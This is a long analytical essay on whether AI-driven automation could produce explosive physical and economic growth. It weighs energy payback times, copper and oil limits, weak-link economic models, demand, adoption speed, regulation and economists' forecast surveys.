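Few humanoid robots have been made so far, so cumulative production can still double many times. Forethought repeats a calculation that starts from 100,000 humanoids ever made and multiplies both total and yearly output by 100,000, which takes 16.6 doublings. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling, they would fall by about 97.5%. The same fall would cut UBTECH's average 2025 price from $106,000 to about $2,600. For a 70-kilogram robot, that is $37 a kilogram. A typical new car costs less than that per kilogram, so the cost of materials alone doesn't rule out such a price.

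Cheaper robots would hardly speed up the economy, however, because they are already a small expense in Binder's model. The main costs are buildings, machinery, metals and power, which industry has been producing for a long time. At today's rate of mining, it would take 35 years to double the total amount of copper ever dug up, and copper has been getting harder to extract. Learning should therefore be faster in new products than in the old industries that account for most of the cost. Newer kinds of equipment, such as solar panels and batteries, are an important exception.

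### Energy payback

Energy sets a different kind of limit, because it comes partly from physics instead of prices. The energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to deliver as much energy as its makers used to build it. Binder's example is a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so it pays back in ten days. If *T* is the payback time, an economy that runs on these panels can't grow faster than

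*g* = 1/*T*

The growth rate here is 0.1 a day, or a doubling every seven days. Even if nothing else needed energy, the panels could not supply enough to double their number any sooner.

The same reasoning works for any industry that uses its own product, as steel mills use steel. The table gives Binder's estimate of how many days each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, including the capital it uses indirectly through its suppliers. The right-hand column is for an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity from today's large solar farms.

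| Industry | Today's energy mix | Solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |

With today's energy mix, no single industry comes close to limiting growth on its own. Ignoring delays, the whole economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, because each industry has to supply all the others as well as itself. With solar power, electricity alone caps growth at 0.64 a year, and the whole economy's maximum falls to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. Delays would lengthen that, and Binder elsewhere estimates that an electrified economy's doubling time is closer to two years than one.

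Studies that add up the energy used to make each component also find payback times of around a year for present-day power sources, so this is among the better-supported numbers in the subject. Even if energy were free, the rate for today's economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

#### A solar farm that lasts one year

Today's panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder asks how little material a solar system would need if it only had to last one year. He worked out a design with Claude that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over fields. Machines would unroll a thin film on the ground and staple it down with steel pins. The film would contain two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites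 are a family of crystals that absorb light well.

A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. The batteries that store power for the night and the cables that carry it to factories take much more energy to make. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it.

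The factories that make all this also take energy to build. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, contains about as much energy as passes through it in 16 days. In a slow economy that cost is spread over years of output and hardly counts. When the economy doubles every few weeks, most cells are new and have made little metal so far. Adding up 36 such processes, Binder finds that factories lengthen the payback time by 154*g* days, where *g* is the growth rate per day. The limit becomes

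*g* = 1 / (10.4 + 154*g*)

which gives a *g* of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Counting the time needed to build the factories raises that to 16 days. His four designs, with and without storage or long cables, range from 9 to 23 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, the version with storage and a long cable would take about 32 days.

Several parts of the design are untested. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them at scale. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again, and they rely on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year. Claude estimated the required mass of most of the factories. If any of these figures were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would still be weeks, so Binder trusts the general scale more than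 the exact figures.

Two weeks is a limit on how fast energy production could double, not a forecast for the whole economy. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains. An advanced chip now spends about 90 days inside the plant. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 85-fold in that time, so the plant would have to start about 85 times as many chips as the economy could use when production began. Binder assumes that AI could cut the 90 days to 30, which would reduce the multiple to about four. For an economy that needs new chips for each new robot, a doubling time of months seems much easier to defend than one of weeks.

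### Running into the Earth

Faster growth reaches physical limits sooner. An economy that doubled every six months would reach ten times today's size after about 3.3 doublings, in less than two years.

Copper may be the metal that most limits how fast industry can double. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the average ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% now, as miners have worked through the richest deposits. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as has been mined in all of history.

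| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore used | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are usually locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times the size of today's, built by today's methods, would also need more copper than the 5 to 6 billion tonnes that geologists estimate exist in usable deposits. The past ore grades in the table are measured, and the later rows are extrapolations.

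Even so, a shortage of copper would probably change designs rather than stop growth. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and carries the same current at half the weight, though in a thicker cable. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger than copper ones, which is a problem in a robot's finger but acceptable in most machines. Industry uses far more iron than copper by weight, but even at ten times today's output, producing a tonne of iron would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment as it does now. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

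Scarcer elements could cause trouble even though industry needs only small amounts of them. The strongest motor magnets need dysprosium, and miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths to get enough. Ferrite magnets, the alternative, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. A reader of the series calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver, which are used in electronics, from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy's entire output, though manufacturers would use far less at such prices.

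#### Oil, gas and coal

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. By his estimate, roughly a third of past consumption went into constructing today's buildings and machines. Doubling the economy would therefore take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Reaching five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains.

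In that series, Binder also writes that a tenfold economy is impossible under any assumptions about oil. A reader replied that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and Binder answered that he meant only today's production methods. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal much longer. Long before coal ran out, burning it would severely damage the climate. An industrial explosion that avoided this would need to switch to electricity early, and would slow down if it had nothing better than today's solar farms.

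#### Land and waste heat

Land and materials would limit the growth of solar power. Replacing the 18 terawatts the world uses now with Binder's thin film would take about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite needs, would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and other recipes might avoid caesium. Covering all the land on Earth would give about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times today's use. Growing from 18 terawatts to that limit would take only 8.4 doublings, or about four months if each doubling took two weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's thousandfold growth in energy use would need panels at sea, better panels or a different source of power.

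Other sources would eventually heat the planet directly. Today's energy use of 18 terawatts is about 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. If energy use grew about a hundredfold, nuclear or fusion plants could therefore warm the Earth as much as that doubling does. Solar panels would add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

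In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, on technosphere.blog, Carsten Herrmann-Pillath dismisses explosive growth because of heat. He argues that computing always gives off heat, that AI systems are especially wasteful, and that efficiency savings lead people to use more. He adds that faster product cycles would use up more materials. These arguments support the existence of a limit, but he gives no numbers for how far away it is. The figures above leave room for roughly six to eight doublings of energy use, so an economy could grow explosively for several years before reaching the limit.

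### Flies, rats and very small machines

Living things copy themselves much faster than any factory. A pair of fruit flies can have several hundred offspring, which mature in about ten days, so with enough food their numbers could double every day or two. Rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use such comparisons to suggest that the doubling time of robots might eventually fall to days or weeks.

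The rat is the more useful comparison because it has muscles, eyes, sensitive paws and a brain. Evidently, a complicated body can be copied within weeks. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected to treating biology as the limit. He argued that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah's speed is not the limit for vehicles.

But rats eat food that other organisms have already made, such as the starch and protein in grain, and need to do little more than break it down and rearrange it. A factory starts with rock. By one rough estimate, making industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, while an animal uses about one megajoule per kilogram for its raw materials. If machines handle 1 to 10 watts of power for each kilogram they weigh, they would take between four months and three years to process enough energy to make their own weight in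 new machines. This crude calculation doesn't use prices, but its result still roughly matches Binder's range.

This objection only partly applies to plants. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and can double in under two days, and the fastest algae double in a few hours. They get their carbon from the air and their minerals already dissolved in water, so they never have to crush or smelt anything. They also don't produce materials that can carry electricity over long distances or hold up a roof. These doubling times have been measured, but copying an industry is a much harder job.

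#### Nanotechnology

Advanced nanotechnology would be an attempt to combine the two, using machines as small as cells to build a much wider range of things than cells do. Smaller parts travel shorter distances, so at the same speed they finish each movement sooner. The shed-sized machine shop relies on the same principle. No one has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and estimates of its speed are guesses within physical limits.

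Binder thinks those limits still apply to nanomachines. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and cables much like ours, and would double in weeks. If they used power where and when they collected it, they would mainly have to build solar film, and he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days.

Crowding would slow them as well, because a single tiny machine sheds heat easily but a thick pile of them can lose heat only through its outer surface. Each one would also have to carry all the equipment for building and repairing itself, as a cell does, while an excavator can be repaired in a workshop. And a cell's chemistry works only at mild temperatures, so it couldn't be used to make molten steel.

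Machines that fed on plants and animals could avoid smelting, but they would destroy the living world. Starting from one kilogram and doubling every day, they would weigh a trillion tonnes, about as much as all life on Earth, in 50 days, so their growth would soon end.

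## Why growth might stay slow even with capable robots

Physical limits leave room for years of very fast growth, but few economists expect it. Many accept that AI and robots could become very capable but doubt that the economy would speed up much. The historical record supports this doubt. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

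### Weak links

Jones explains why growth might stay slow by pointing to weak links, tasks that no amount of other work can replace. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals leaked in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks. For each task, firms use workers or machines, whichever cost less. Different tasks are poor replacements for each other, just as a car maker can't make up for missing wheels with extra paint. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. (Kording and Marinescu used the same measure for physical and intelligence work.) Suppose a group of tasks that makes up a share *s* of the economy became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

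(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 0.9%. Jones and Tonetti take the work people can do at a computer to be a third of the economy. An unlimited supply of that work would raise output by 19%, or by 50% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5.

They then simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, so growth speeds up. The table shows how much higher income per person would be than if growth had stayed constant. The May figures come from Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

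| Version and assumption | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, automation follows its past pattern | 4% | 19% |
| March 2026, same assumption | 3% | 13% |
| May 2026, same assumption | 4% | 15% |
| March 2026, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | 140% | unlimited, if machines can do every task |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry only marks the point where the equations stop describing a real economy. But the same model produces both a 13% gain and an explosion, depending mainly on how fast machines improve. The past pattern is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. That minimum would be 0.1 points if automation had gone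 at half the speed ChatGPT reported.

### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder replies that a few tasks only people can do would limit growth less than they seem to, because workers can move to those tasks as robots take over the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Suppose a factory has 20 tasks and 100 workers, five on each task, and machines take over 19 of the tasks. If the 95 workers they replace go home, the remaining five can do no more than before, so output stays the same. If all 95 move to the last task, it has 100 workers instead of five, and output can rise twentyfold.

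Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise when machines do 95% of the tasks without limit, but it keeps the number of workers on the remaining tasks fixed. In an appendix to the January version, they show what happens when the freed workers move to those tasks. The table combines the two calculations, starting from an economy in which people do everything.

| Where the freed workers go | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
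|---|---|---|---|
| They stop working | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| They all move to the remaining tasks | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold figure assumes the strictest case, in which tasks can't replace each other at all. So on this point the weak-link model, if anything, allows more growth than his figure does.

Jones and Tonetti's simulation already lets workers move freely between tasks, but growth is still slow, partly because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly and partly because much of the gain has already happened. By their count, people did only 19% of all tasks in 2023. Cutting that to 5% would put 3.8 times as many workers on each remaining task. Binder's one in 20 is a share of the tasks people do now, so it would be about 1% of all tasks on Jones and Tonetti's count.

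In a real economy, many freed workers could not switch jobs quickly. The last tasks might include tuning a chip plant or repairing a machine at a remote mine, and few office workers could learn these in a month. If only a fifth of the 95 workers could switch, the last task would have 24 people and output could rise 4.8 times. AI coaching would help, and the pay would be very good because the whole factory would depend on those workers.

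#### Whether machines ever do the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti find that if some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks are calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

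Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the twentyfold growth runs out. If the first doubling took four years and later ones took one to two years each, they would have roughly 7 to 11 years to do it. They would also have a strong reason to hurry. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve every task at once, while real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase by investing in them.

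Most of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as teaching kindergarten, don't matter for building factories. A shortage of electricians can delay a steel mill, though a new factory is much easier to wire than an old house.

The two sides are also forecasting different things: Jones and Tonetti forecast income, while Binder forecasts physical output. When goods become very cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on them and more on things that still need human time. Economists call this cost disease. If physical production were a third of the economy and became unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that total output would rise by 19%, the same as for computer work. A country could therefore have an enormous number of new factories and drones while its economic statistics showed a modest boom.

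Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect disappointing results from robots that can do most of the work in a supply chain, but a poor reason to expect slow physical growth once machines can do nearly all of the work in mining, energy, construction and manufacturing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reaches a similar view and forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The post attributes almost all of the gap to different assumptions about when robots will do general labour as well as a typical person. It puts that date around 2030 and takes Jones's slow forecast to imply the 2040s or later. Given how poorly robot hands still perform and how quickly they wear out, 2030 looks too early.

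### Who would buy the output

Factories produce things because somebody eventually wants them. A family with a good car doesn't want another one next month, so if an economy doubled every year, lack of demand might limit its growth long before the supply of ore did.

In the early years, factories would mostly sell to each other. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model makes machinery, metals and power stations, and sells them to the owners of new factories. This only postpones the problem of weak demand, since investors would stop building if they expected nobody to buy the final products.

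The world's unmet needs are a better answer. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Davidson and Hadshar similarly expect cheap physical labour to help end hunger and disease. But tenfold growth is only 3.3 doublings, which would take about six to nine years on the timing used above. People also can't always pay for what they need. Robots would take over many of poor people's jobs, so governments or the robots' owners would have to give them income or goods. Jones notes that an economy this rich would have an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. However, these countries redistribute far less to people abroad.

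Demand could also shift towards more elaborate goods rather than a larger number of them. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives the example of hospital scanners, which often cost over $1 million because skilled people make them in small numbers with specialised equipment. If AI made that skill cheap, people might buy much better medical care instead of ten houses each. This growth would need less steel and concrete, which weakens the case for physical output doubling every year.

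Governments are the customers least likely to decide they have enough, because a government that fears its neighbour wants more drones than the neighbour has. Governments were also the buyers in most of the wartime expansions that Denain and Rivière studied, which were among the fastest on record. A lack of demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the first three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on what governments and a small number of very rich owners wanted to build.

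### How quickly firms would change

A technology can work for decades before most firms use it well. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 desert race that first showed they could work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

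Binder accepts that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years. He considers this unimportant compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or trains, because firms already know how to use a capable worker. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

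His comparison works better for office work than for robots, which firms have to buy, install and maintain. But an industrial explosion needs only a few firms to build automated factories and reinvest what they earn. By Binder's formula for starting an automated sector, starting with very little outside investment delays the result by only about eight years. Factory work also tends to be on the easy side of the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because a machine can measure whether a part fits. Slow change in existing firms would matter most among suppliers, because a new robot factory that buys its bearings from an old-fashioned company has to wait for that company to expand.

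### Whether governments would hold back

Voters might not want rapid growth driven by robots, and governments could limit it. Binder agrees that regulation would slow robots down but thinks that stopping them would be very hard. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead, and Binder concludes that some country would, since it would become vastly richer within a few years.

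Governments have sometimes managed to hold back useful technologies. American farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996, while the European Union has let its own farmers grow almost none. This restriction has lasted more than 25 years even though European farmers compete with American ones. But the crops raise a farm's profits only modestly, so Europe gave up little, and its livestock farmers import modified soya anyway.

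Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, because they give a country so much power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine do today. Most countries held back because the great powers pressed them to, because allies promised to protect them, and because making bomb material takes large plants that inspectors can watch. But the great powers kept their own weapons, so similar restraint would still leave an industrial explosion running in a few countries.

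Other cases support Binder's view. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Japan's shoguns restricted gun-making and most foreign trade from the 17th century until American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. Restraint failed there once a stronger industrial power arrived, as Binder predicts.

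The gains from automated industry would be far larger than those from modified crops, so one country's refusal probably wouldn't last if its rivals went ahead. But at first an automated economy would need advanced chips from a handful of companies, and large factories and power stations are hard to hide, so Binder is too quick to say that such an economy could be built almost anywhere. If the United States, China and the countries that make chip equipment agreed, they could probably hold others back for some years. That agreement would be hard to reach, because an automated factory that makes tractors looks much like one that makes tanks, and no arms treaty has limited a great power's whole industry.

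Ordinary rules could slow growth even without a treaty. In the earlier calculation, an average construction lag of five years lengthened the doubling time from 10 months to 35. If permits and lawsuits caused delays that long, a country would lose most of its potential growth rate, although it would still grow by about 27% a year.

### What is possible and what is likely

These replies make an industrial explosion more believable, but they don't establish how likely it is. The complaint that Binder shows only what could happen is fair, because his growth rate applies only if several other things happen first. For example, someone might put the chance of capable robots by 2040 at 50%, the chance that nearly all industrial tasks are automated soon afterwards at 60%, and the chance that at least one large country permits it at 80%. The chance of all three would then be 24%. These numbers are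 invented, but they show that a person can accept all of Binder's arithmetic and still think an explosion by the 2040s unlikely.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024, estimating that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those within ten years, or roughly 5% of all tasks. Saving about 15% on those tasks would raise productivity by around 0.7% over the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his estimate to economic growth of 2.19% a year instead of 2.07%, and compares it with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30% or more.

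Binder complains that Acemoglu in effect froze AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years, which is a fair criticism of his estimate as a forecast for the 2030s. Jones and Tonetti also cite Aghion and Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Acemoglu's estimate covers software that reads, writes and recognises images, so it provides little evidence about an economy with general-purpose robots.

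*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people to imagine much better AI. Its respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year. Economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030.

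Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate that doubles an economy in 20 years. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports a median of 5.3% among the AI experts, which doubles it in 13. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that disagreement about AI's abilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts. The rest is uncertainty or disagreement about how the same AI would affect the economy.

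The survey counts against Binder's claim that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, because most respondents still predicted low growth when told to assume very capable machines. However, the scenario covers many tasks but not all of them, and in a weak-link model that difference can determine whether growth is modest or explosive. The forecasters also had no example of an economy that could build its own workers. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, the sceptic Matt Clancy points to several transformative technologies that didn't cause it. He still gives it some chance, because growth has sped up before and a few Asian economies had double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries.

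The survey's answers also predate most of the 2026 robot results. If robots soon work reliably in factories, economists may raise the 14% figure, but they would probably change their growth forecasts only after seeing factories expand without hiring.
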